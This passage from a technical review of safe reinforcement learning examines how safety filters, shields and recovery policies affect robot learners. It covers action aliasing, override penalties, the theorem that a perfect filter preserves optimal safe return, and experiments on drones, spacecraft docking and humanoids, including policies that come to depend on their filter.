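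Penalties can do lasting harm to learners that rate their own behaviour, including its random exploration, instead of the best available action. Suppose crossing the bridge takes many small steps, and the filter corrects an average of three random movements per crossing. A penalty of 1 per correction lowers the bridge's value to this learner from 8 to 5, below the path's 6. The robot then chooses the path, even though it is the worse route, because the filter doesn't correct it there. A penalty below 2/3 would have avoided this, but to calculate that limit the designer would have to know the rewards and the number of corrections in advance.

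### Many proposals, one executed action

At the fork, the learner can try all three routes and compare them. A machine that chooses steering angles or motor forces has infinitely many actions and cannot try them all, so its learning algorithm usually improves the policy through small adjustments. Many such algorithms train a task critic, a network that estimates the return from each state and action. The algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the task critic's estimate most steeply, and adjusts the policy to move its action that way.

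A projection filter, which executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, can remove part of this gradient. The robot in the previous section was walking beside a drop, at the closest distance allowed. If it proposes a step 10 centimetres forwards and 10, 5 or 1 centimetres towards the drop, the filter removes the sideways movement and the robot steps 10 centimetres forwards. It therefore receives the same reward and reaches the same next state in all three cases.

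Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). With a single limit, the proposals that lead to the same action lie on a line at right angles to the boundary of the safe actions. The aliasing is worse at corners, where two limits meet. If an obstacle also limits the robot to 10 centimetres forwards, every proposal that breaks both limits produces the same step, so the learner can't distinguish proposals in a whole wedge of the action space.

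Learning can stall when small changes to the proposed action don't change the reward. Let y be the sideways part of a step in centimetres, positive towards the drop, and let the reward for the executed step be −(y + 4)². The best step is y = −4, which is safe and earns 0. If the task policy proposes y = 5, the shield changes the step to y = 0, which earns −16. Proposals of 4.9 and 5.1 also earn −16, so the policy stays at 5 instead of moving towards −4.

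A recovery policy that ignores the proposed action causes more aliasing than projection does. Projection preserves the forward part of the step, so the learner can still find out whether a longer stride would help. If the recovery policy always moves the robot 10 centimetres away from the drop, every rejected proposal leads to the same movement, whatever its forward part.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

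Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of connecting a projection filter to a learner.

The first design treats the filter as part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it without the learner observing the correction, and the task critic learns the return that follows each proposed action. This is the continuous-action version of storing the proposed action, and it requires no change to the learning algorithm.

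In the second design, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the task critic learns only about executed actions. Each policy update also calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the filter's output. This gives the learner explicit information about the filter, which might be an advantage.

Gros and colleagues had already derived the correct gradient for this second design. The program has to multiply the task critic's gradient by a matrix M, which depends on the limits in force at that moment. For flat limits,

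M = N Nᵀ,

where the columns of N are perpendicular directions of unit length along which the executed action can still move. For the robot beside the drop, the only such direction is forwards. Suppose the task critic's gradient is 3 in the forward direction and −8 in the sideways direction, meaning that the robot should take longer steps and move away from the drop. (The −8 is the slope of −(y + 4)² at y = 0.) Multiplying by M leaves 3 and 0. At the corner, where the obstacle blocks forward movement too, it leaves 0 and 0, and the policy learns nothing from the step.

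The formula correctly drops the −8, because a small change in the sideways proposal has no effect on what the robot does. Gros and colleagues show that a program that leaves out M will generally follow a biased gradient. But even the correct gradient reflects only the effect of small changes, and here the proposal must move through a range where small changes have no effect before the robot does better.

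Policies that choose actions at random need a different calculation. Their learning algorithms typically make an action more probable if it turned out better than expected, which requires a formula for the action's probability density. Projection makes that formula unusable for executed actions. If the robot's sideways proposals are spread evenly around zero, half of them end up at exactly zero, where the density has an infinite spike. Gros and colleagues prove that the program can instead use the density of the original proposal together with the value of the executed action. This is again a form of relabelling, since the update attributes the executed action's result to the proposal. Their only experiment is a small simulated system with two state variables, so their contribution is mainly mathematical.

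### The same best policy, but different learning

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both designs, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the filter turns the proposal into a safe action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The same network therefore produces the same behaviour in both. Every safe action is also available in both, because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged.

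The proof assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so any blend of two safe actions is also safe. This guarantees a single nearest safe action. Markgraf and colleagues consider the assumption mild because engineers usually approximate the safe actions with a convex set anyway. The assumption fails for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side but must not drive straight ahead. An engineer would have to rule out one side to satisfy it, and the theorem does not account for the return lost by doing so.

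For some algorithms, the two designs are also identical during learning. A2C, a standard method for policies that sample their actions, trains a task critic that rates states rather than actions. The choice of which action the program stores does not affect this critic, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is the same in both designs.

The effect of aliasing also depends on where the filter sits in TD3, a standard method that trains a deterministic policy with a critic that rates actions. With the filter in the environment, a perfect task critic would give all aliased proposals the same rating, so its gradient at right angles to the boundary would be zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. Real critics are imperfect, and the remaining slope in their estimates can happen to move the policy in a useful direction. With the filter in the policy, M removes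 the gradient at right angles to the boundary exactly, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore predicted that aliasing would do more damage with the filter in the policy.

The analysis doesn't cover PPO or SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms. Its theorems don't apply directly to Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their task policy with SAC and used a recovery policy instead of projection.

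### Restoring the lost gradient

A fixed penalty breaks the tie at the fork, but it doesn't help a learner that relies on gradients. If every override costs 1, the robot beside the drop earns −17 for proposing 5 and −17 for proposing 4.9. The penalty has to grow with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues use

h = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²,

where the weight w sets its strength. With w = 1, a proposal of 5 costs an extra 25 and a proposal of 4.9 an extra 24.01, so the learner has a reason to move towards the safe actions. They cite earlier work, including tests on a real quadrotor, in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents trained with fixed penalties or none.

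With the filter in the environment, the program subtracts h from the reward. This doesn't work with the filter in the policy, because M would delete the new gradient along with the old one. Two other remedies bypass the filter:

- A per-sample loss adds h directly to the quantity that the policy's training minimises. It considers only the present step. Its pull also fades as the proposal approaches the boundary, so it can bring an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set but not into the interior.
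- A penalty critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce, is a second network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties after a proposal. The program adjusts the policy to lower this estimate as well. Because the estimate includes later steps, it can favour actions that leave the machine more room, and in their illustrations the policy reaches the interior of the safe set.

The penalty critic is the better remedy for the robot beside the drop, because the robot's best step is 4 centimetres inside the limit. The simpler loss would be enough if the best safe step were straight ahead, along the boundary.

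### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested all the variants in simulation, with seven training runs for each. The first two tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor. The third was to control a building's battery and heat pump, keeping the indoor temperature near a target while limiting the electricity bill. The fourth was a navigation task with three obstacles, at least one of which always stood between the start and the goal.

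The table shows average returns with TD3. All are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The result for each remedy is the best from four values of w between 0.1 and 2.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
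| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy in every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicted. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Both remedies improved the policy design in all four tasks, and at least one of them always matched or beat the environment design with a penalty. The per-sample loss did best in the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and the penalty critic did best in the other three.

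The comparison somewhat favors the remedies, because each remedy's result is the best of four, while the unmodified versions had only one. Small gaps between methods also mean little; in the navigation task, the standard deviation was around 20 for every method in the table. The per-sample result for building energy needs particular caution, because the paper lists identical figures for TD3 and A2C at all four weights, probably through a copying error.

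A reward penalty can reduce the number of overrides, but fewer overrides are not a reliable sign of a better policy. In the quadrotor task, a penalty weight of 2 reduced the average from 194 overrides per episode to 46, and the return improved. In the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated overrides, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the filter rarely intervened even without a penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

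With A2C, the two unmodified designs gave identical results, as the proof requires. On the pendulum, both had a return of −177.1. A reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the per-sample loss raised it to −7.1. In the navigation task, unmodified A2C had a return of −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and every remedy lowered it. A reward penalty of weight 1 lowered the return to −50.2 and increased overrides from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the worse results in this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance, and to how well A2C already performed without the remedies.

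Putting the filter in the policy also takes more computation, because the program has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Compared with putting the filter in the environment, training took 3.6 times as long for the navigation task, 6 times as long for the pendulum, and about 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the building. The navigation filter needed the least computation because it only checked whether one action belonged to a known set, while the others checked that every state the system could reach at the next step was safe. Markgraf and colleagues regard the unmodified environment design as a strong baseline, especially where the penalty weight is hard to tune, and recommend the improved policy designs when the higher return justifies the extra computation.

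## Do interventions slow learning or lower final performance?

A safety filter can lower a robot's performance in different ways, which arguments about filters often confuse. At the fork from the first section, the ledge is worth 9 on average, but a designer who allows no falls has to settle for the bridge, worth 8. This loss of 1 comes from the safety requirement itself, so every safe method has it. If the filter is stricter than the requirement and wrongly rejects the bridge too, the robot can only take the path, worth 6, and loses another 2. A better filter would avoid this second loss.

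The third drawback is slower learning, meaning that the robot needs more trips to find the best route the filter allows. But a filter can also speed up learning. Suppose repairing the robot after a fall takes as long as 20 trips. Since one ledge trip in ten ends in a fall, each attempt at the ledge loses two trips' worth of time on average, which a filter saves by blocking the ledge. However, if the filter substitutes the path every time the robot proposes the ledge, it can also delay the discovery of the bridge.

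A comparison with an unconstrained learner combines the performance lost to the safety requirement with any lost to the interventions. In the obstacle test by Sue and colleagues, for example, the unfiltered car scored far higher mostly by driving through the obstacle, so much of that gap comes from the requirement to avoid it.

### A perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Oh and colleagues set out to refute a common view, which they attribute to Gros and colleagues among others, that enforcing hard safety constraints during training limits what a learner can finally achieve. They prove that the second cost is zero for a perfect filter. Such a filter has two properties:

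- whatever the task policy proposes, the executed action keeps the system in the safe set, whichever next state the environment produces;
- if the proposed action already does this, the filter executes it unchanged.

The task policy learns in the filtered environment described in the previous section, where a rejected proposed action produces the effect and reward of the action that replaces it.

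The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. The environment, the rewards and the filter must also stay the same over time. The proof compares the best return in the filtered environment with the best return of any safe policy in the original one.

1. Take any safe policy. It proposes only actions that keep the system in the safe set, because leaving the set always brings some chance of a later failure. The filter changes none of these actions, so the policy earns the same return in both environments. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return.
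2. Take any policy in the filtered environment, however reckless. The filter makes every executed action safe, so the policy and the filter together act as a safe policy in the original environment and earn the same return there. The best filtered return therefore can't be higher than the best safe return.
3. The two best returns are equal.

The same argument applies to nearly optimal policies. If a policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe return.

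The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. If the robot proposes the ledge at the fork, a perfect filter might substitute the bridge or the path. In either case, the robot can still earn 8 by proposing the bridge. A poor substitute may slow learning, but it doesn't lower the best return the robot can reach.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the end of learning and doesn't limit how long learning takes, so the robot might need ten trips or a million to find the bridge. Like Alshiekh and colleagues with their shields, Oh and colleagues also prove that convergence guarantees carry over to the filtered environment, but only if the algorithm still tries enough different actions there. Q-learning with a table of values has such a guarantee, but most algorithms that use neural networks don't.

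Real filters are also imperfect. If a filter is safe and never changes but is too strict, then by the same reasoning the learner can still reach the best return, but only among the actions the filter permits. If it blocks the bridge, the robot can't earn more than 6. If the filter lets unsafe actions through, safety is no longer guaranteed.

The filter must stay in place after training as well. If it replaces every proposal to take the ledge with the bridge, a policy that always proposes the ledge is optimal in the filtered environment but unsafe without the filter.

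Many learned filters also violate the assumption that the filter stays the same. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield that updates its model of the environment from the learner's experience. The first update came after 1,000 episodes. In three of the test environments, updates lowered the reward until the task policy adapted to the new shield.

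### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety problems. A small car with two driven wheels had to learn two tasks inside a square wall. In Goal, it had to reach a fixed point while avoiding four pillars. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a failure and ended the episode.

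One study compared two filters that used the same kind of learned safety policy and reachability critic. The value-based filter checked the critic's score against a threshold. The rollout filter, a form of model predictive shielding, simulated the safety policy for up to 100 steps and treated a near stop as the safe end point. A stationary car stays safe, so this filter doesn't depend on the critic being accurate, but it needs a simulator at every step.

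The task policy learned with SAC, a standard algorithm that rewards varied behaviour and reuses stored experience. The comparison also included SAC without a filter and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep expected safety violations within a set limit. Each method used five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout filter, the car had no failures in either task on any seed. Errors in the critic led to some failures with the value-based filter, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered learners ended with about the same return as plain SAC. On Circle, the learner with the rollout filter earned a clearly higher return than the others. CPO did much worse within the step limit on both tasks, though with longer training it caught up with the others on Goal and matched plain SAC on Circle.

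The rollout filter also made learning substantially faster on Circle, but hardly faster on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layout of the tasks explains this. On Circle, driving faster earns more reward, but a fast car that has not yet learned to steer well often hits the wall. The filter prevents these crashes, so more of the training data comes from useful driving. On Goal, the shortest route to the target often misses the pillars anyway, so there are fewer crashes to prevent. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the value-based filter prevented many of the same crashes on Circle without the same gain in learning speed. That filter's errors may have let too many crashes through or blocked too much good driving.

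The comparison of learning speed leaves out the training needed to build the filter. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the step limit for Goal and 13 times the limit for Circle. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car, surroundings and definition of failure, so it can eventually save more steps than it took to train. But even if the filter halved the training for a task like Circle, it would take about 27 such tasks to save 2 million steps.

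The comparison with CPO is also uneven. The main text describes the networks as equally large for all methods, but the appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for SAC. The comparison with plain SAC doesn't have this problem, and it matters most for judging whether the filter slows learning or lowers final performance.

### A problem with a known answer

Nobody knows the best safe return on Circle, so the test could not show whether the filtered learner reached it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a much simpler problem that allows this check because its exact solution is known. A vehicle on a straight track can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward draws it towards points 2 units from the centre, so the best safe behaviour is to drive to the edge of the permitted zone and stay there.

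The table gives average returns, and values closer to zero are better. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns only from its current policy's actions. FAITH trains PPO together with a learned safety critic and a network that corrects unsafe proposed actions.

| Controller | Return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact barrier function as the filter | −219.40 | 100% |
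| FAITH, with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained with a simplified filter, lax setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. This is the most direct confirmation of the theorem so far, though on a very small problem. FAITH lost another 1.24 because its filter is approximate. Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees nothing for a learned filter.

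In the last row, a vehicle that left the zone in every run earned a reward of −187.46, so staying inside lowers the reward by at least 32.

The simplified filter ignores the limit on acceleration and caps the speed at a fixed multiple of the distance to the edge. Half a unit from the edge, the vehicle can stop in time from a speed of 1. The filter allows only 0.25 with a multiple of 0.5, the cautious setting, and 1.5 with a multiple of 3, which is too fast. The cautious setting lowered performance by 22 compared with the exact solution, so a badly designed filter reduced performance far more than a good learned one.

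Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk at a given speed while keeping out of protected areas. An unfiltered walking policy stayed out of these areas in 80.4% of runs. With FAITH, the humanoid stayed out in 99.95% of runs, and the requirement to avoid these areas and the filter together reduced the return by about 3% relative to the unfiltered policy.

In a harder version, a push at the start of each run could knock the humanoid off balance. FAITH's return was 35% lower than without a filter, which Zhang and colleagues explain by the robot giving up its balance to fall away from the protected area. A simpler filter on the walking command kept the robot out of the area in 84.5% of runs, against 85.5% for FAITH, with a return only 6% below the unfiltered one, so the need to stay out of the area doesn't alone explain FAITH's loss. However, FAITH intruded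 less deeply in the runs where every method failed.

### When the two policies push against each other

A robot can get stuck at the point where the recovery policy takes over. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot towards the target until the risk score exceeds the threshold, and the recovery policy then drives it back. The robot moves back and forth at the edge of the danger zone without making progress. They call this the adversarial phenomenon and report that it can persist after the policies have converged.

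This is consistent with the theorem, because if there is a safe way around the obstacle and the filter permits it, the best policy in the filtered environment takes it. But the task policy has to discover that it should first steer sideways, and action aliasing makes this harder because, until then, every proposal to drive straight ahead has much the same result.

The task and recovery policies can also help each other. If the obstacle is behind the robot and the target is in front, the recovery policy pushes the robot towards the target. Wang and colleagues expect learning to speed up in such cases, so the filter's effect can depend on where the obstacle is.

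Their remedy is an extra reward that teaches the task policy to agree with the recovery policy in dangerous places:

extra reward = α · f(risk) · ⟨proposed action, recovery action⟩.

The function f rises from about 0 in safe places to 1 in dangerous ones, and α sets the strength. The last factor is the dot product, which is positive for two movements in similar directions, negative for opposite directions and zero at right angles. Suppose the recovery policy proposes one unit straight back, with α = 0.5 and f = 1. A proposal to drive one unit towards the obstacle then loses 0.5, a sideways step loses nothing, and a step back gains 0.5. The robot at the edge of the zone now has an incentive to try going sideways. However, if α is large, the robot could also gain by lingering near the obstacle to collect the reward for retreating.

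Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with several obstacles, averaging over five runs. The filtered learner earned more reward and had far fewer violations than an unconstrained one, so getting stuck did not cancel the benefit of the filter. The ratio of average reward to average cost was 1.32 without a filter and 2.56 with one. Adding the extra reward raised the ratio only to about 2.67. They don't report how often the robot got stuck or how much reward it lost, so the size of the problem is unclear.

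A poor backup policy can also undo the task policy's progress, as the braking backup did at the rotating walls in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Actions that the learner never gets to try

Filters can also slow learning by limiting exploration. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* is cautious where a lack of data makes its estimates uncertain, so places the learner visits often seem safer than places it has hardly seen. With this kind of shield, learners reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while a shield with the true model let them explore more freely.

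Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest study of these effects, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, with 10 random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started between 100 and 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached.

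The table shows how often the trained agents docked successfully in the two-dimensional version. The filter was active in all these tests and switched to a backup controller whenever the spacecraft was about to leave a predefined safe set.

| Training | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 2% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 0.3% |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 4% |
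| Filter, penalty for each override | 88% | 0.1% |
| Filter, executed action stored instead of the proposal | 0% | 6% |

Training with the filter clearly helped PPO. The zero in the last row fits the previous section's account of what an algorithm should store, because PPO adjusts the probability of actions its own policy proposed, not the filter's replacements.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that SAC benefits less from filtering than PPO does, and that a filter without a penalty can harm it. They reason that SAC tries unfamiliar actions, and the filter keeps it from learning what the unsafe ones do. But SAC almost never docked in any set-up, and they acknowledge that the reward had been tuned for PPO. On the pendulum, which gives a fairer comparison, SAC improved more slowly with the filter but ended with practically the same return, 983.9 against 983.1 out of a possible 1,000. Filtering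 doesn't always harm SAC, since in Oh and colleagues' work SAC with a filter and no penalty learned at least as well as SAC without a filter.

They rate penalties as generally more important than the filter, largely because agents trained with penalties earned higher returns. But the test return included the safety penalties, even for agents that had never received them in training. Measured by the success rates in the table, the filter alone helped PPO more than the penalty alone. The result was the opposite in the three-dimensional version, which used a different filter. There, success with the filter rose from 50% to 89% when each override was penalized.

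Filters that switched to a backup at the last moment led to higher returns with less training than filters that made the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues explain that small corrections begin earlier and keep the learner away from the boundary, so its data are less varied. One small-correction filter stopped PPO from improving at all in the three-dimensional task. This is surprising given action aliasing, since a small correction preserves more of the proposed action than a complete takeover does. The freedom to explore before the takeover seems to have mattered more here.

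The study also raises doubts about some earlier reports of faster learning. When Hamilton and colleagues repeated published comparisons, they found that some filtered agents had started from easier positions, some unfiltered agents had to learn to continue after a crash, and some researchers had tuned only their own method. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

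### Training with the filter or adding it later

A designer worried about slow learning could train the task policy in a simulator without the filter and add the filter afterwards. The policy would then explore freely during training, but it would not learn how the filter changes its actions.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the two approaches on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. It received 50 commands per second and could earn up to 1 point for each. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the figure exactly and stay inside the area. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe plan available.

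In the modified training, the filter corrected the drone's actions, each correction carried a penalty proportional to its squared size, and every episode started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. All the task policies used PPO with five seeds, and the filter was active in the tests below.

| Training | Return | Training steps outside the limits | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
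| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

Without a filter in the test, the policy in the first row scored 222.1. Adding the filter lowered its score by about 22 points. The policy trained with the filter recovered 14 of those points. The remaining 8 are a rough estimate of the combined loss from the safety limits and the filter's caution. These differences are small compared with the spread between test flights, which had a standard deviation of about 14 to 17 points.

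A simple penalty for leaving the permitted area recovered 10 of the 14 points without any filter in training. The result was similar on a real drone after training in simulation. The return was 263.5 with no filter or penalty in training, 311.7 with a penalty alone, and 316.1 with all three changes. Training with the filter therefore mainly improved safety during training and speed, and it raised final performance only slightly over a well-chosen penalty. Too large a correction penalty removed most of that gain (last row).

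Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that agents trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the standard agent. A fairer measure is the number of steps needed to reach a fixed return of 200, which fell by a factor of 2.5 compared with the standard agent and 1.8 compared with the fastest agent with a penalty.

Part of this gain comes from the starting states. Only the agents with the third change started every training episode in a safe state, and this change improved learning considerably even on its own. The standard agents also kept flying after leaving the permitted area, so they spent most of their training in places the filter would never let them visit. Hamilton and colleagues criticise unequal comparisons like this, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues openly made the change in starting states part of their method and tested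 every combination of the three changes.

In FAITH, too, the task policy did worse when it couldn't adapt to the filter. Zhang and colleagues removed the filter's effect from the task policy's training and changed nothing else. On the straight track, the return fell from −220.64 to −230.45. On a version of the Circle task, it fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. They suspect the task policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data with poor examples for the filter to learn from. The drop on Circle is large, but it comes from only three seeds, and the results without filtered training varied widely.

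Another variant trained the task policy with a fixed, pretrained filter and scored 18.5 on Circle, close to the full method's 19.2. Learning the filter and the task policy together did no visible harm here, even though the theorem assumes a fixed filter.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar benefit for controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command. When the controllers were trained without the override and its penalty, their average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart and pole, so they sent commands more often. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

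If a shield becomes available only after training, the task policy can adapt to it without more practice in the real environment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that uses a model to simulate its own actions and the shield's corrections, then updates its ratings from these simulated steps before choosing a real action. At the fork, such an agent could learn from simulation that proposing the ledge leads to the path, and switch to the bridge before its first real trip. The method needs a good enough model of both the environment and the shield.

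### When a filter is worth having during training

A filter speeds up learning when pursuing the reward leads the learner into danger and a failure wastes a lot of time, as on Circle or in the lava world of Pranger and Könighofer. It helps little when the best routes are already far from danger. It can slow learning when its replacement actions keep returning the robot to the same place, or when the learner can't identify which of its proposals caused the override. In such cases, a modest penalty that grows with the size of the correction often helps.

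Final performance depends most on the quality of the filter. On the straight track, the overcautious filter lowered performance by 22 points, leaving the filter out of the task policy's training lowered it by about 10, and the errors of a good learned filter lowered it by about 1. A designer who has to choose should therefore make the filter more permissive, as far as safety allows, before adjusting how the task policy learns from it.

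Training that needs fewer steps can still take more computing time. In the drone simulation, training with all three changes needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but each step took five times as long, so reaching that return took about twice as much computing time. On a real drone that receives 50 commands a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. The filter's extra 9 milliseconds would fit into that time, so needing fewer steps would reduce flying time.

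## Is the task policy safe once the override is removed?

A task policy that never fails behind a filter can still be dangerous without it. If the filter at the fork sends the robot over the bridge whenever the task policy proposes the ledge, both proposals get the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer the bridge. If the policy ends up proposing the ledge, the robot never falls during training, but it falls on one trip in ten once the designer removes the filter.

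If the filter substitutes the path instead, the task policy learns to propose the bridge, but only because the bridge earns a higher reward. If the bridge closes for repairs, proposing either the ledge or the path earns a reward of 6, so the task policy again has no incentive to avoid the ledge.

The task policy also has no experience of the situations that the filter prevented. If a vehicle's filter always brakes in time, the policy never has to learn when to brake, and nobody knows what it will do at combinations of speed and distance that never came up in training.

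Designers may still want to remove the filter, because it can require a simulator, a fast computer or a human supervisor that the finished machine won't have.

### Testing with the filter switched off

In an ablation study, Hamilton and colleagues measured how often this problem occurs by testing every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and again with it off. They call an agent dependent on the filter if its return and success rate drop sharply without it.

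The table shows average results for PPO in the spacecraft docking tasks. A switching filter hands control to a backup controller at the last moment, while the other filters make the smallest safe correction. The last column shows how many steps per docking attempt the spacecraft spent over a speed limit with the filter off.

| Task and filter | Override penalty in training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations, filter off |
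|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, predefined safe set | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| 2D, switching, predefined safe set | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| 2D, switching, simulated backup | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D, switching, simulated backup | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, smallest correction, predefined safe set | no | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| 2D, smallest correction, predefined safe set | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
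| 3D, switching, simulated backup | no | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| 3D, switching, simulated backup | yes | 89% | 92% | 1 |

The agents in the first row docked almost as often without the filter, but they were speeding on about two thirds of their steps, so the success rate alone is not enough to judge safety. The filter may not have caused the speeding, because agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty were also speeding on about half of their steps. Nothing in their reward discouraged it.

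An override penalty prevented dependence in two of these four set-ups. It may have failed in the other two because it was so small. Each override reduced the reward by 0.001, so the 108 overrides in a typical attempt in the fourth row reduced it by about 0.11, while docking added 1. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations lost at least 0.1 for each step over the limit. The small size can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty worked in two set-ups. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work. They found that dependence varied between random seeds, so the same set-up could produce both dependent and independent agents.

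On the pendulum, PPO did not come to depend on the filter when the program stored the proposed actions. The reward there is highest when the pendulum stands upright, far from the safety limit, so the agent learns to avoid danger from the task reward alone. When the program stored the executed actions instead, PPO did become dependent. Removing the filter reduced the average return from 851 to 307, and the pendulum crossed the limit after an average of 65 of the 200 steps.

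Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was less common with SAC than with PPO. The pendulum results fit this, but the docking results are less reassuring. In two-dimensional docking with the smallest-correction filter, SAC agents trained with an override penalty had a return of about 0 with the filter on. With it off, their return fell to −42 and they committed 283 violations per attempt. Their success rate can't be used to detect dependence because they almost never docked, with or without the filter.

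When agents were tested without the filter, the most effective training was the kind that used only a penalty for violations and no filter. Agents trained this way broke a limit about once per attempt. Their success rate in the two-dimensional task ranged from 68% to 93% across four repetitions of the same training, so smaller gaps in the table mean little. This training also requires the agent to commit real violations, which a filter is supposed to prevent. If training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with an override penalty, preferably the switching kind with a predefined safe set.

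A more recent experiment shows that a backup can end up controlling the system most of the time. When *Learning When to Act* fixed the time between commands on the pendulum, instead of letting the controller choose it, the override acted on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like a standard linear controller.

### Ending the episode at each override

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method for training a task policy behind a filter and then deploying it without the filter. SAILR differs from Recovery RL in when it intervenes and in what the learner experiences after an intervention.

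Let μ be the backup policy and Q̄(s, a) the estimated discounted chance of failure if the machine takes action a now and μ controls it from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the corresponding estimate if μ also chooses the present action. SAILR intervenes when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η.

The difference on the left is called the advantage. The rule blocks a proposal only if it is riskier than the backup's action by more than the threshold η. Suppose the backup fails half the time from the machine's current state, and the proposal carries a risk of 0.52. An ordinary threshold of 0.05 on the risk itself rejects the proposal. SAILR with η = 0.05 accepts it, because it is only 0.02 riskier than the backup's action. The backup therefore only has to be safe from the machine's starting states.

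When SAILR intervenes, the backup takes the real machine to safety, but the episode recorded for the learner ends with the proposed action and a penalty. The theory uses rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 1. If the fork's rewards are divided by 10 to fit that range, proposing the bridge earns 0.8, proposing the path earns 0.6, and proposing the ledge earns −1. The learner never receives the reward for the backup's route, so the choice of route no longer matters and the ledge no longer ties with the bridge.

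A penalty for overrides can still fail if an early action makes a later override unavoidable. Suppose the learner earns 1 by entering a corridor where, one step later, every available action triggers an override with a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.9, entering is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and staying out is worth 0, so the best policy enters, and it fails when deployed without the override. If the override comes 20 steps later, even a penalty of 8 is too small, because discounting reduces it to 0.97.

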